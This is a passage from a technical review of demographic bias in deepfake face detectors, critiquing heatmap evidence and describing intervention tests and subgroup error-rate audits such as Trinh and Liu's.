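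Cheng and colleagues describe their pictures as "non-cherry-picked", which suggests they chose them without looking at the heatmaps. This prevents deliberate selection, but a small sample can still mislead. Suppose that half of all maps are hottest at the mouth and half at the upper face, regardless of the person's gender. If Cheng and colleagues showed one face per group and dataset, they showed six men and six women. The chance that all the men's maps would be hottest in one region and all the women's in the other is 2 × (1/2)¹², or about 1 in 2,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a perfect split by gender, but they describe only a tendency.

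The comparison of white and Black men would rest on only two faces each. If half of all maps have a trait, such as including the nose, the chance that both maps from one group have it and neither from the other does is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 8. Six pairs of groups can be compared this way within the two genders, and each pair could differ in several regions, so at least one such contrast is likely to appear by luck. The racial differences are therefore much weaker evidence than the gender difference.

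### Skin texture as a stand-in for forgery evidence

Ezeakunne and colleagues make a different argument, because the maps they criticise do not differ between groups. EfficientNet-B4, an ordinary detector trained on AI-Face, spread its heat over facial skin in every group. But it wrongly flagged between 8.9% and 33.0% of real faces depending on the group, with the highest rates for people with dark skin. They conclude that the detector had learned skin texture as a substitute for forgery evidence. (Their summary measure puts the largest gap between groups at 17.6 percentage points, although by its definition it should be at least the 24.1 points between those two rates. The gap is large by either figure.)

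The explanation is possible, because dark skin in a badly lit photograph can lose fine detail through compression, and a detector that has learned to associate smooth skin with generated faces might then flag it as fake. But the heatmaps add little support. They looked alike in all groups, so they cannot explain why the error rates differed. Heat on the skin could also come from skin tone, lighting, camera noise or a generator's pixel pattern, as well as texture.

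Skin may even be the right region for a detector to use, because AI-Face includes many entirely synthetic faces. A detector that found forgery traces all across such a face would also produce broad heat over the skin.

*FairReL* gives a reason to doubt the texture argument. Using faces from DFDC, it separates a detector's internal features into coarse and fine spatial patterns. Demographic groups differed most in the coarse patterns, which carry overall skin tone and lighting, while real and fake faces differed more in the fine ones, which carry texture and edges. If this also holds for AI-Face, fine skin texture is more likely to contain evidence of forgery than a demographic cue. The two papers used different networks and data, so this result does not refute the texture argument.

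The new detector's maps are also inconclusive. Ezeakunne and colleagues trained an Xception network and compared its maps with those of EfficientNet-B4, so the change of network could explain part of the difference. Maps from an Xception with ordinary training on the same data would have been a better comparison. The team also considers heat anchored to facial landmarks better than heat spread over the skin, but a detector that relied on lipstick would also produce heat concentrated at the mouth.

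Ezeakunne and colleagues checked what the features contain by using a linear probe to identify which of the six groups a face belonged to. Always choosing the largest group would have been right for 17.0% of faces. The probe identified the group correctly for 55.1% of faces with EfficientNet-B4's features and 41.1% with those of the new detector, despite its uniform maps. The researchers accept that their method changes how the classifier uses demographic information but does not remove it. The probe's lowest accuracy, 22.1%, was with features from PG-FDD, an earlier fairness-trained detector. PG-FDD therefore had the least group information in its features, but it did not treat the groups most equally, since its largest gap in error rates between groups was 9.6 percentage points, against 1.5 for the new detector.

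### Similar maps with unequal errors

Heatmaps that look similar across groups occur with both small and large gaps in error rates, and so do heatmaps that differ. The gap in this table is the largest difference between any two groups in either the share of real faces flagged as fake or the share of fakes caught.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Maps differ by group | EfficientNet V2-L on GBDF: 1 point | Effort on DFDC: 40 points |
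| Maps look alike | Ezeakunne and colleagues' detector on AI-Face: 1.5 points | EfficientNet-B4 on AI-Face: 24 points; FairReL on DFDC: 30 points |

The gap sizes are not strictly comparable, because GBDF has two groups while the others have up to six, and the highest and lowest scores tend to be further apart when there are more groups. But the table still shows that nobody can judge a detector's fairness from its heatmaps. On DFDC, FairReL's heatmaps look more consistent than Effort's and its gap is ten points smaller, but the gap is still 30 points.

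One reason heatmaps can hide differences between groups is that each map is usually rescaled to its own highest value. Suppose a map shows exactly how much each region adds to w · h + b, and *b* is −1. On one real face, the cheeks add 0.2 and the mouth 0.1, so the sum is −0.7 and the score is 0.33. On another, the cheeks add 2 and the mouth 1, so the sum is 2 and the score is 0.88. After rescaling, the two maps are identical, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags only the second face. If the detector responded ten times as strongly to one group's skin as to another's, the rescaled maps would not show this difference at all.

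Zhang and colleagues do not specify which dataset the faces in their heatmaps came from, so the maps may reveal little about the data of interest. On GenFace, the dataset used for training, PG-FDD's gap was 0.21 points on a measure that combines true and false positive rates. On FF++, which it had not been trained on, the gap was 10.36 points and its AUC was 0.52, close to chance. Similar maps from GenFace would fit the small gap there but would not predict the large one on FF++. Maps from FF++ would explain the output of a detector that could barely tell real from fake.

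LipForensics, another of Nadimpalli and Rattani's detectors, provides a more direct test of whether using the same region of every face leads to equal treatment. It receives only greyscale crops of the mouth, so its heatmaps cannot highlight the eyes or cheeks for anyone. Nadimpalli and Rattani trained five detectors on each of two datasets and tested them on four. LipForensics had the smallest gender gap in equal error rate in only two of the eight combinations, so their tables do not support their claim that the mouth crops gave it the smallest gap in most experiments. When trained on GBDF and tested on Celeb-DF, it had the largest gap, at 2.4 points compared with 1.2 to 1.4 for the others.

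LipForensics also differs from the other detectors in analysing mouth movements over 25 frames, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the crop. But it does show that restricting a detector to one region is not enough to make its errors equal across groups, even when the input leaves out hair, eye make-up and colour.

### A fairer detector with the same map

Heatmaps may also fail to register a change that makes a detector fairer. Szandala, Ezzeddine and colleagues (2025), in *Fair-FLIP*, adjust only the last layer of a detector that has already been trained, in their case a transformer. For each feature *i*, they calculate how much its average value varies between ethnic groups. They rescale this variation to a number vᵢ that is 0 for the least variable feature and 1 for the most variable one, and then change the feature's weight:

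new wᵢ = wᵢ × (1 + α − vᵢ)

Szandala and colleagues set α to 0.25, which cuts the most group-dependent feature to a quarter of its weight and raises the weight of the least group-dependent one by a quarter. They report improvements of up to 30% in their fairness measures, which compare the worst-served group with the best-served one. Accuracy fell only from 87.3% to 87.1%.

Whether a heatmap could show this change depends on how it is made. Attention rollout could not, because it uses only the attention weights inside the transformer, which Fair-FLIP leaves untouched. Its maps would be identical before and after, so they would not be evidence that the detector still used demographic cues or that it had stopped using them.

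Grad-CAM can register the change in principle, because its gradients pass through the last layer. If *l* is the output for "fake" before σ, hᵢ is feature *i* and *A* is an activation earlier in the network, then

∂l/∂A = Σᵢ wᵢ ∂hᵢ/∂A.

Changing the weights changes this sum, but the map changes shape only if the weakened features draw on different parts of the face from the strengthened ones. In a hypothetical example, one feature measures lipstick and another a seam around the mouth, each with a weight of 1. Fair-FLIP reduces the lipstick weight to 0.25 and raises the seam weight to 1.25. The output now depends far less on lipstick, but all the heat is still at the mouth.

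Methods such as LIME and SHAP, which hide regions and rerun the detector, have the same limitation. They would show that hiding the mouth now changes the score by a different amount, but they hide the lipstick and the seam together, so they could not show which of the two had lost influence.

If instead the lipstick feature drew on the mouth and the seam feature on the jaw, the same adjustment would move heat from the mouth to the jaw. The improvement would be visible only because the two cues lay in different places. Cheng and colleagues' retrained detector might be such a case, but its broader, more uniform maps are also consistent with a detector that had found additional forgery traces and still used demographic cues.

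### What a better comparison would look like

None of the five studies shows enough pictures to support a finding about a whole group. If the heat were at the mouth for 60% of men and 40% of women, a study would need about 100 faces of each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Six groups would require about 600 faces, and real and fake faces would each need their own sample.

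FF++ is well suited to such a study because it includes four forgery methods and manipulation masks. Researchers could take the fakes made by one method, align the faces to a common shape, and compare how much of the heat falls inside the mask for men and for women. Annotators who name the hottest region should not know which group or detector a map belongs to, so it would be better to show them the map on a neutral outline than on the face itself.

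If the difference between men's and women's heatmaps disappeared when each forgery method was examined separately, the mixture of methods would be the likely cause. If it persisted on fakes but not on real faces, a possible cause would be that the same method leaves traces in different places on men's and women's faces. A difference that persisted on real faces as well would have to come from the faces themselves or from the way they were photographed, and it would justify saying that the detector responds to different regions in men and women. Researchers would still need an intervention to find out whether lipstick, a beard or skin tone changes the detector's score.

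## Tests that separate a shortcut from forgery evidence

An intervention test can change either the forgery artefact in an image or the demographic cue, so the smallest useful experiment has four images, one for each combination. Suppose a detector gives them these invented scores:

| | Man | Woman | Effect of the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Forged | 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 |
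| Effect of the artefact | +0.80 | +0.62 | |

The artefact raises the score by 0.71 on average and the attribute by 0.11, so this detector responds mostly to the artefact. At a threshold of 0.5, all four verdicts are right. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.25 to catch fainter fakes, the detector still classifies both forgeries and the authentic man correctly, but it flags the authentic woman as fake. A test that used only fakes would have shown an attribute effect of 0.02 and missed this problem.

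Part of the contrast between 0.20 and 0.02 comes from σ, which compresses differences between scores near 1. Before σ, in the sum w · h + b, the attribute adds 1.35 to the authentic face and 0.25 to the forged one. If it had added 1.35 to both, the forged woman would score 0.97. Either the detector relies less on the attribute once it finds an artefact, or the artefact is fainter in the woman's picture. The four scores fit both explanations. They also can't isolate the effect of gender unless the man's and woman's pictures match in sharpness, lighting and everything else, and achieving that match is the hard part of the tests below.

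### A formal definition from fake speech

In their July 2026 paper on fake speech, Rubio and colleagues express their two requirements for a shortcut as formulas. *S* is the true label, *Z* the traces inherent in the synthesis, *C* an incidental property of the production process, and *Ẑ* the detector's internal representation. The detector has a "confounded shortcut dependency" on *C* if two conditions hold:

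1. P(S | C) ≠ P(S) in the training data
2. P(Ẑ | C, Z) ≠ P(Ẑ | Z)

The first formula describes the link between *C* and the label, and the second means that the representation contains information about *C* beyond what can be inferred from the genuine traces.

In Rubio and colleagues' main experiment, *C* was the stretch without speech at the beginning or end of a recording, which differed between real and fake speech in the training collection, ASVspoof 2019. They added four seconds of silence to the start of the test recordings and measured an error score that combines missed fakes and false alarms at a fixed threshold. For a detector trained without any safeguard against this shortcut, adding silence to the fakes raised the score from 0.004 to about 0.26. Adding it to the real recordings as well made almost no further difference, so the increase came from fakes passing as real. For a detector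 whose training included trimming the silence, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.30 when only the fakes had extra silence, and improved slightly when all recordings did.

The researchers report the first result as a 64-fold increase, which exaggerates the effect because the starting cost was close to zero. On the 2021 edition of the collection, the cost rose by only 57%, which they interpret as a sign that the shortcut now had little effect. But the absolute increase was still 0.17, compared with 0.26 in the first result.

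The experiment may also have a flaw. These detectors take in about four seconds of sound, so if the software kept only the start of each recording, the added silence would have displaced nearly all the speech and the genuine traces in it. Silence added at the end avoids this problem and still raised the cost to about 0.18, so the detector's reliance on silence is well supported.

The GSM telephone codec raised the cost by similar proportions in both detectors (81% and 68%), as expected from domain shift. Filtering out all sound below 2 kHz made every detector much worse, including those trained on audio with the silence trimmed, probably because it removed real evidence of forgery.

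For faces, the first condition is easy to check by comparing each group's share of the fakes with its share of the real videos. The second is too weak, because a detector can encode gender without giving it any weight in the last layer. A useful definition for faces must also require that the score changes when the cue changes.

Researchers can test whether an audio deepfake detector relies on silence by altering the silent parts of a recording. These contain hardly any traces of speech synthesis, so altering them leaves the evidence of forgery almost intact. This test is harder to apply to faces, because the same pixels of lips, skin and hair can hold both the demographic cue and the forgery artefact.

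### Adding an artefact to the same face

The most direct test of whether a detector uses forgery evidence is to take an authentic frame, add an artefact or swap in the matching fake from the same video, and compare the detector's scores before and after. The person, hair and lighting stay the same, so a higher score shows that the output depends on something the manipulation changed. Yermakov and colleagues ran this kind of test in their pasting experiments but did not compare demographic groups.

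The test can fail because forging a frame also involves cropping, resizing and resaving it, which may itself raise the detector's score. Researchers can control for this by running the authentic frame through the same software without altering the face. If the score rises less for women than for men, the artefact may be fainter on women's faces, or the detector may respond to it less.

*RLDF* (2026) is a dataset of fakes in which only part of the face is altered, so researchers can vary the artefact while keeping its location fixed. When eight face-swapping methods changed only the eyes, the detector's AUC was 0.85 for BlendFace, which leaves faint seams, and at least 0.96 for E4S and FaceDancer, which leave stronger traces. If a group difference grew and shrank with the strength of the trace, that would suggest the artefact causes it.

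Researchers can also compare a real frame with its fake inside the network, by subtracting the real frame's features from the fake's. *Paired Geometric Supervision for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* (2026) then removes from this difference the directions in which real faces vary most. Of the settings tested, removing 512 directions made the type of manipulation easiest to identify from what remained. This suggests that forgery traces are at least partly separate from ordinary variation between faces. The paper calls the removed directions an identity subspace, but real images also vary in pose, lighting and camera, so the subspace probably contains more than identity.

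### Changing the make-up on the same picture

The complementary test keeps the artefact and changes the demographic cue. *Fairness Evaluation in Deepfake Detection Models using Metamorphic Testing* (Pu, Kuan and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering method for cases where nobody can specify the correct output for every input. Testers instead specify how the output should behave when the input changes. Here the rule was that make-up should not change the detector's verdict.

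The researchers trained MesoInception-4, a small detector, on real faces and Face2Face fakes, with equal numbers of men and women. A program located 68 landmarks on each test face, coloured the areas where eyeliner, eyeshadow, blusher and lipstick would go, and blurred the result.

| Added make-up | Fakes of men caught | Fakes of women caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| Eyes or cheeks only, light | 85–86% | 90–91% |
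| Lipstick only, light | 10.2% | 33.4% |
| Eyes, cheeks and lips, light | 6.5% | 24.3% |
| Eyes, cheeks and lips, medium | 7.8% | 28.1% |
| Eyes, cheeks and lips, heavy | 21.5% | 50.7% |

The precision figures imply that light make-up reduced the share of real men's faces the detector flagged as fake from about 17% to 0.4%, and of real women's faces from about 12% to 0.5%. The detector had not become better at recognising real faces in any useful sense, because it called nearly everything real.

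Pu, Kuan and colleagues conclude that the detector is biased by gender, partly because the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 3.7 percentage points without make-up to 13.8 with heavy make-up. The output clearly depends on something the make-up edit changed, but that is unlikely to be gender. If the detector treated make-up as feminine and feminine faces as real, it should have missed more of the unedited fakes of women than of men, but it caught slightly more.

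A simpler explanation is that the lipstick, a blurred patch of colour over the lips, hid traces of the forgery. Face2Face changes expressions, so it leaves many of its traces around the mouth. This fits the large effect of lipstick and the small effect of make-up elsewhere. The effect may have been smaller for women because some already wore lipstick, so the edit changed their pictures less.

In a companion paper, *Metamorphic Testing-based Adversarial Attack to Fool Deepfake Detectors*, Lim, Kuan and colleagues (2022) found the same drift towards "real" in a second detector. To check that painted make-up affects detectors as real make-up does, they collected fakes of people who already wore make-up, and both detectors missed more than half. But the detectors were trained only on Face2Face, one of the four forgery methods used to make these fakes, and they missed nearly all fakes from the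 other three even without added make-up. The check therefore cannot show that make-up caused the misses.

Editing a face is itself a manipulation, which complicates any test of this kind. A detector whose score rises after someone digitally lengthens a man's hair may have correctly detected the edit. One control is a sham edit, such as repainting the lips in their own colour with the same blur as the edit being tested. Another is to edit in both directions. Suppose that adding lipstick raises the score by 0.15 and removing it from other, comparable faces raises it by 0.05. Traces of editing shift the score in the same direction both times, while the change in lipstick shifts it in opposite directions. If the effects add up, editing contributes 0.10 in both cases, and the lipstick itself adds 0.05 when present.

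Checking that the edits look natural is less conclusive. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) used deepfake tools to alter faces for a study of bias in judgements of pain. Neither human assessors nor a deepfake detector identified any of the 300 edited images as fake. This result supports using the images to study pain judgements, but a different detector might still respond to traces that this one missed. Screening the images with the detector under test would be worse, because it would discard the images whose scores had risen.

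### Generating faces with chosen attributes

Researchers can avoid editing by generating every face from scratch. In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) defined groups of attributes such as hair colour, skin tone, face shape and make-up. They used two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, to produce four faces for each of the 46,656 possible combinations. They then tested five detectors, four of them trained on FF++, and examined the effects of 25 attributes.

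For each attribute, "bias risk" compares the true positive rate (TPR) for faces with and without it, among faces that share all other attributes. The difference is averaged over all combinations of those other attributes and then over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Because the TPR averaged over all thresholds equals the mean score, bias risk is the difference in mean score. A second version takes the largest difference in TPR at any single threshold.

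The largest differences were around five percentage points. In the paper's opening example, blond faces tended to score lower than black-haired ones, so more of the blond fakes passed as real. After correction for 250 comparisons, blond hair had a significant effect in five of the ten pairings of detector and generator, while baldness and the absence of make-up each had a significant effect in eight. Lamsaf and colleagues write that detectors consistently catch fewer fakes of men, but this effect was significant in only four pairings.

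Matching the faces on other attributes made the test more sensitive. With the detector CapsuleNet, an unmatched comparison of faces with and without heavy make-up gave a p-value of 0.72, while the matched comparison gave one that rounds to zero.

A difference in detection results between blond and black-haired fakes could come from the detector or from the generator, which may draw blond hair more convincingly. Lamsaf and colleagues tested this by comparing detectors on the same images. They reasoned that if the generator were responsible, all the detectors should show similar effects. The effects were only weakly correlated across detectors, so the team attributed the effects to the detectors.

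This reasoning works only for flaws that every detector can pick up. If StyleGAN left a repeating pattern in dark hair, a detector sensitive to fine texture would catch more dark-haired fakes, but one that relied on seams would not. The reported results suggest that the generator matters. The detector UIA-ViT showed significant effects for 17 of the 25 attributes on StyleGAN faces and for none on Stable Diffusion faces. CapsuleNet also showed effects only on StyleGAN faces.

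They also argue that imbalances in the training data are not the cause, because they found no strong positive correlation between an attribute's effect and its frequency in FF++. But for Stable Diffusion faces, they found strong negative correlations (−0.93 for Xception and −0.81 for UIA-ViT) that need an explanation. Frequency alone also doesn't show whether an attribute is linked to the label "fake".

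The design has two further limits. Crossing all attributes produces requests for bearded children and bald people with blond hair, which a generator may render badly or not at all. Because all these faces are synthetic, the main experiment can measure missed fakes but not false alarms, which were the only errors in the four-image example. For authentic faces, the researchers used photographs of celebrities, in which attributes occur in their usual combinations, so they could only compare whole groups.

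### Comparing heat with the altered region

To help explain why heatmaps differ between men and women, researchers can compare the share of heat inside the manipulation mask for each group, one forgery method at a time.

Suppose the mask marking the altered region covers the mouth and occupies 10% of the picture. If half the heat falls inside the mask for both men and women, but on the upper lip in men and the lower lip in women, the forgery traces are probably in different places for the two groups and the heat follows them. If only 20% of the heat falls inside the mask for women and the rest is on the cheeks, the detector is responding to something outside the altered region. This could be a demographic cue or the surrounding skin, which a detector needs in order to detect a mismatch in colour.

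*Quantitative Metrics for Evaluating Explanations of Video DeepFake Detectors* (2022) offers two measures: the share of the 100 most important pixels that lie inside the mask, and the share of all heat inside it. The paper acknowledges that neither measure distinguishes heat concentrated on an artefact from heat scattered evenly across the mask. Large masks are therefore of little use. The mask of a full face swap contains the eyes, nose and lips, so a detector that relied on lipstick would score very well.

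Fakes with small altered regions make the test stricter. In *RLDF*, one part of the detector assigns a forgery score to each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. As the altered region grew from the eyes to the whole face, the high-scoring area grew too, although the detector was trained without masks. These maps are averages over all test images. Splitting them by gender would show whether the scores follow the altered region equally well in men and women.

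The comparison inherits any unfaithfulness in the heatmaps. It also cannot explain false alarms, because authentic faces have no altered region.

### Removing gender from the features

*Amnesic Probing* (2020), a paper on language models, introduced a way to test whether a network uses the information a probe finds in its features. The method is to remove that information and see whether the output changes.

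For a deepfake detector, the procedure could start with a linear probe for gender. Let *g* be the direction the probe has found, scaled to length 1. Projection removes the part of the features that lies along it:

h′ = h − (g · h) g

Removing the gender direction g just before the last layer changes the sum w · h + b by −(g · h)(w · g). In the four-image example, the sums for the authentic man and woman differ by 1.35. Suppose g · h is −1 for the man and +1 for the woman, and w · g is 0.675. The gender direction then accounts for the whole difference, and removing it gives both faces a score of 0.18. If w · g is 0, removing the direction changes no score, however accurately the probe predicts gender.

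Networks usually encode gender along several directions, so researchers may have to train a new probe after each removal until probes do no better than chance. Removing many directions can damage any network, so *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes two controls. Removing the target information should have a larger effect than removing the same amount of random information, and putting the target information back should restore the original performance.

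In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) found that a deepfake detector contained information that predicts the label but hardly affects the output. They used 16 directions, most of which correspond to parts of the face, to describe the features of an Xception trained on FF++, and measured how the output responded to each. The direction they call "real-mouth" was active in 93.4% of real training images and only 4.1% of those made with the DeepFakes method. A probe could easily use this direction to separate the two groups, but it had a negligible effect on the detector's output.

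Other directions did affect the detector's verdict. When Vanian and colleagues replaced the values of all 16 directions in one image with those from another, the verdict matched the one for the second image in 87.3% of cases. Targeted changes to individual directions corrected the verdict on 99.8% of misclassified images. Changing random directions by the same amount would show how much of this success came from the size of the change alone. Nobody has published such an experiment for a gender or race direction in a deepfake detector.

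Removal tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the women in the probe's training set are mostly fakes, the "gender" direction will include forgery evidence, and removing it will change the scores even if the detector ignores gender. Training the probe only on authentic faces reduces this risk. A network may also encode gender in a way that no linear projection can fully remove, so unchanged scores after linear removal do not rule out a shortcut. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that thorough removal often requires deleting so many dimensions that the features become less useful for other purposes.

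In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), deleting a single direction from the raw pixels of images stopped a linear classifier from recognising who wore glasses, but did so crudely, by adding something like sunglasses to every face. The paper also found, in text, no clear link between how easily a classifier could predict gender and how unequal the errors were. The same mismatch appeared in the comparison of deepfake detectors by Ezeakunne and colleagues.

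A more computationally demanding method varies how much demographic information the network learns. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* adds a second output that predicts a patient's age and trains many versions of the network, some to encode age more strongly and others less. If unfairness rises and falls with the amount of age information, the network is probably using age as a shortcut. The test needs a wide range of encoding strengths, and it detects a shortcut without measuring its size.

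### Breaking or reversing the link

A shortcut should stop helping when the link between group and label disappears, and it should mislead the detector when the link reverses. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) created such a link by making an attribute such as blond hair coincide with the class label in 98% of the training images, then tested the network on 1,000 images in which the attribute and the label were unrelated.

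Another check requires only existing data. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, examines cases where a cue is present but the label contradicts it. For a deepfake detector, these would be authentic faces from a group overrepresented among the training fakes. A higher false positive rate for this group than for others is consistent with a shortcut, but it could also arise because the group's photographs are darker or more compressed.

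Training two detectors on data with opposite links between gender and label separates these explanations. Suppose women make up 60% of the fakes and 40% of the real videos in one training set, and the shares are reversed in the other. Trained on the first set, a detector that used gender exactly as the data warrant would add ln 1.5, or 0.41, to the sum for every woman and subtract the same for every man. The gap between women and men would be 0.81 for this detector and −0.81 for one trained on the second set.

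Suppose the measured gaps on authentic test faces are 1.0 and −0.6. Their average, 0.2, doesn't depend on the direction of the link and is perhaps there because the women's photographs are blurrier. The remaining 0.8 changes sign with the link and is due to the shortcut. The two training sets must otherwise match in people, forgery methods and image quality, and the test would need repeating with different random starting weights.

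Comparisons between ordinary training sets can suggest a shortcut but not establish one. *BabelFake* (2026) reports that the AUC of AVH-Align, an audio-visual detector, differed between men and women by 0.003 after training on one dataset and by 0.043 after training on another. The training data evidently affect this gap, but the two datasets differ in much more than how gender correlates with the label.

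Without demographic labels, researchers can still search for suspicious cues. Yoshii, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2025), in *Fair and Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos*, use generated pictures to find directions in a detector's features that correspond to concepts such as pale skin or baldness. They then group the training videos into clusters and measure how much each concept's association with the label varies between clusters. A large variation suggests an unreliable cue. However, if baldness predicted "fake" equally well in every cluster, it would show little variation but could still be a shortcut.

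### Combining the results

Finding no effect supports a conclusion only if the test could have detected an effect. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an audit of an audio detector, therefore uses an equivalence test to check whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Accuracy was 97.9% for male voices and 98.7% for female ones, and the 99% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to −0.1 percentage points. The interval excludes zero, so there probably is a difference, but the whole interval lies within the chosen margin of two points either way. In the table, "no effect" likewise means an effect shown to be smaller than a stated margin.

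| Results | Supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the cue on authentic faces moves the score more than a sham edit does, and the gap between groups reverses when the training link reverses | Shortcut | The output depends on the cue, and the training link explains why. The detector may use forgery artefacts as well |
| Changing the cue has no effect, but adding the artefact raises scores by different amounts in each group, and the heat stays inside the mask for all groups | Forgery evidence that varies by group | The artefact differs in strength or position between groups |
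| Changing the cue moves the score, but a sham edit moves it just as much | Undecided | The detector may be responding to the editing |
| Changing the cue moves the score more than a sham edit does, but the gap stays the same when the training link reverses | Undecided | The output depends on the cue, but the link in the training data does not explain it |
| A probe finds gender, and removing its direction has no more effect than removing random ones | Undecided | The detector may ignore gender or use it in a nonlinear way |
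| The heat leaves the mask in one group only | Undecided | It may mark a demographic cue, a mismatch with the surroundings or an error in the heatmap |
| Heatmaps or error rates differ between groups, and nobody has run an intervention | Undecided | Differences in image quality or in the artefacts could produce the same result |

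## What group-dependent cues do to verdicts

Operators turn scores into verdicts by applying a threshold, usually the same one for everyone. Even a modest shift in one group's scores can then cause many wrong verdicts in that group.

In a hypothetical detector, the sums w · h + b for real faces form a bell curve with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The curve for fakes has the same standard deviation and a mean of 1.5. A score threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a sum of 0. The table shows what happens if a demographic cue shifts every sum in one group by the same amount.

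| Change to the group's sums | Real faces flagged | Fakes caught | AUC within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 1.4% | 78.8% | 0.98 |
| None | 6.7% | 93.3% | 0.98 |
| +0.7 | 21.2% | 98.6% | 0.98 |

An upward shift in a group's scores causes false accusations, while a downward shift causes missed fakes. The AUC within the group doesn't change, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the faces in the same order. Mixing equal numbers of faces from the unshifted group and the group shifted by +0.7 would lower the overall AUC only from 0.983 to 0.977.

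Poor image quality often has a different effect. If dim lighting hides the forgery artefacts in one group's pictures, the curves for real and fake faces move closer together, and the detector can both flag more real faces and miss more fakes. Comparing the two kinds of error therefore gives a hint about the cause but can't confirm it, since blur that resembles a forgery artefact can also raise all of a group's scores.

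### The 2021 audit

Trinh and Liu measured both kinds of error by subgroup. They took real faces from Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), a face-recognition test set with about 10,000 pictures in each of four racial groups. They made fakes from UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 labelled faces, by blending one face into another with the Face X-ray procedure. They blended only faces of the same gender and race, so each fake had a clear gender and race label and no detector could benefit from a demographic mismatch.

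They tested MesoInception-4, Xception and Face X-ray, using the threshold that gave each detector the best balanced accuracy on FF++ validation data. These are the results for Xception trained on FF++ and Blended Images:

| Group | Real faces flagged (FPR) | Fakes caught (TPR) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 6.8% | 89.8% | 0.972 |
| White women | 10.9% | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Black men | 9.4% | 84.6% | 0.938 |
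| Black women | 13.3% | 90.1% | 0.958 |
| Asian men | 10.5% | 91.8% | 0.970 |
| Asian women | 22.4% | 92.7% | 0.948 |
| Indian men | 7.4% | 92.3% | 0.977 |
| Indian women | 13.5% | 93.0% | 0.968 |

Asian women also had the highest FPR with the other two detectors when the training data included Blended Images. In all four racial groups, Xception flagged more of the women's real faces than the men's and caught more of their fakes, as an upward shift would produce. The two differences nearly cancelled out in the total error rate, which was 9.8% for men and 9.9% for women. Trinh and Liu therefore describe the detectors as equally accurate for both genders, although Xception flagged 14.0% of the women's real faces and 7.7% of the men's. Black men had more false positives and more missed fakes than white men, which looks more like weaker separation between real and fake than an upward shift.

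The detector's AUCs for white men and Asian women differ by only 0.024, but it is much less useful for Asian women. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, raising the threshold for Asian women until their FPR matched the white men's 6.8% would reduce the share of their fakes caught to about 76%. The same assumption implies that Asian women's real faces scored 0.73 standard deviations higher than white men's, but their fakes only 0.18 higher.

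Training with Blended Images lowered the detector's false positive rate for both groups, but the gap between them opened because the rate fell much more for white men (from 27.6% to 6.8%) than for Asian women (from 28.7% to 22.4%).

Trinh and Liu compared each subgroup's TPR with that of white men and found all the ratios within or close to a 20% margin. They take this as a sign that the detectors do look for forgery artefacts, as intended, and that nobody built in the disparities deliberately.

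The high TPRs support the part about artefacts, since a detector that used only demographic cues could not catch about 90% of fakes while passing most real faces from the same group. But the detectors could still use a demographic cue on authentic faces, as in the earlier example with four images. The test was also easy in one respect, because its fakes were made by the same procedure as the Blended Images used in training. The 20% margin is lenient too. Black men's TPR was 94% of white men's, well within the margin, yet the detector's miss rate was about 50% higher for fakes of Black men (15.4%) than for fakes of white men (10.2%).

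### When most flagged faces are real

In Trinh and Liu's test data, fakes outnumbered real faces, so most flags were correct. On a platform where fakes are rare, the same error rates would make a smaller share of flags correct. Suppose each group uploads 10,000 pictures, of which 1% are fake.

| | Asian women | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes caught, out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Real faces flagged, out of 9,900 | 2,218 | 673 |
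| Share of flagged pictures that are fake | 4.0% | 11.8% |

About 96% of the flags on Asian women's pictures would fall on authentic images. Catching all 100 fakes would raise the share of correct flags only from 4.0% to 4.3%. When nearly all uploads are authentic, that share depends far more on the false positive rate than on how many fakes the detector catches.

### Newer results

*FairReL*, published in August 2026, reports that an ordinary Xception detector still flags real Black women's faces as fake more than three times as often as real white men's at a shared threshold. The paper does not name the dataset behind this comparison, which matters because some groups have very few images. Its Celeb-DF sample has 81,194 images of white men and 30 of Black women, so a single error in that sample could change Black women's false positive rate by more than three percentage points.

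The DFDC sample is more informative because every group has at least 1,900 images. Xception's AUC ranged only from 0.593 for Black women to 0.616 for white women, but FPR or TPR differed between groups by as much as 37 points. This can happen because the threshold was set on FF++, where it caught 90% of fakes. On new data, the threshold may fall near the middle of a group's scores, where many faces lie close to it. Shifting a bell curve of scores by one standard deviation can then change 38% of the verdicts.

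In *Deepfake: Classifiers, fairness, and demographically robust algorithm*, Agarwal and Ratha (2024) also found large differences with FakeAVCeleb, a dataset with several ethnic groups. Xception's performance dropped by more than 30% for some combinations of ethnicity and gender.

Bei and colleagues tested 13 detectors on their benchmark, DeepFaceGen, which covers 34 forgery methods. The detectors had more trouble with fakes of children than of elderly people, and with dark skin than with light skin. They were also often less accurate on women. Bei and colleagues call the skin-tone result a racial bias in the detectors, but suggest it occurs because shadows and highlights have less contrast on dark skin, which makes artefacts harder to see. They also suggest that generators can imitate children's smooth skin more convincingly than wrinkles.

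Bei and colleagues did not test these explanations, for instance by comparing light and dark skin at equal contrast. But if fainter artefacts could cause an error gap, the gap alone does not prove a shortcut. Equal error rates don't rule out a shortcut either, because a demographic cue can cancel out the effect of a difference in image quality.

### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of fakes, so that 80% of faces scored 0.8 are fake. Calibration makes scores easier to interpret but does not make error rates equal across groups.

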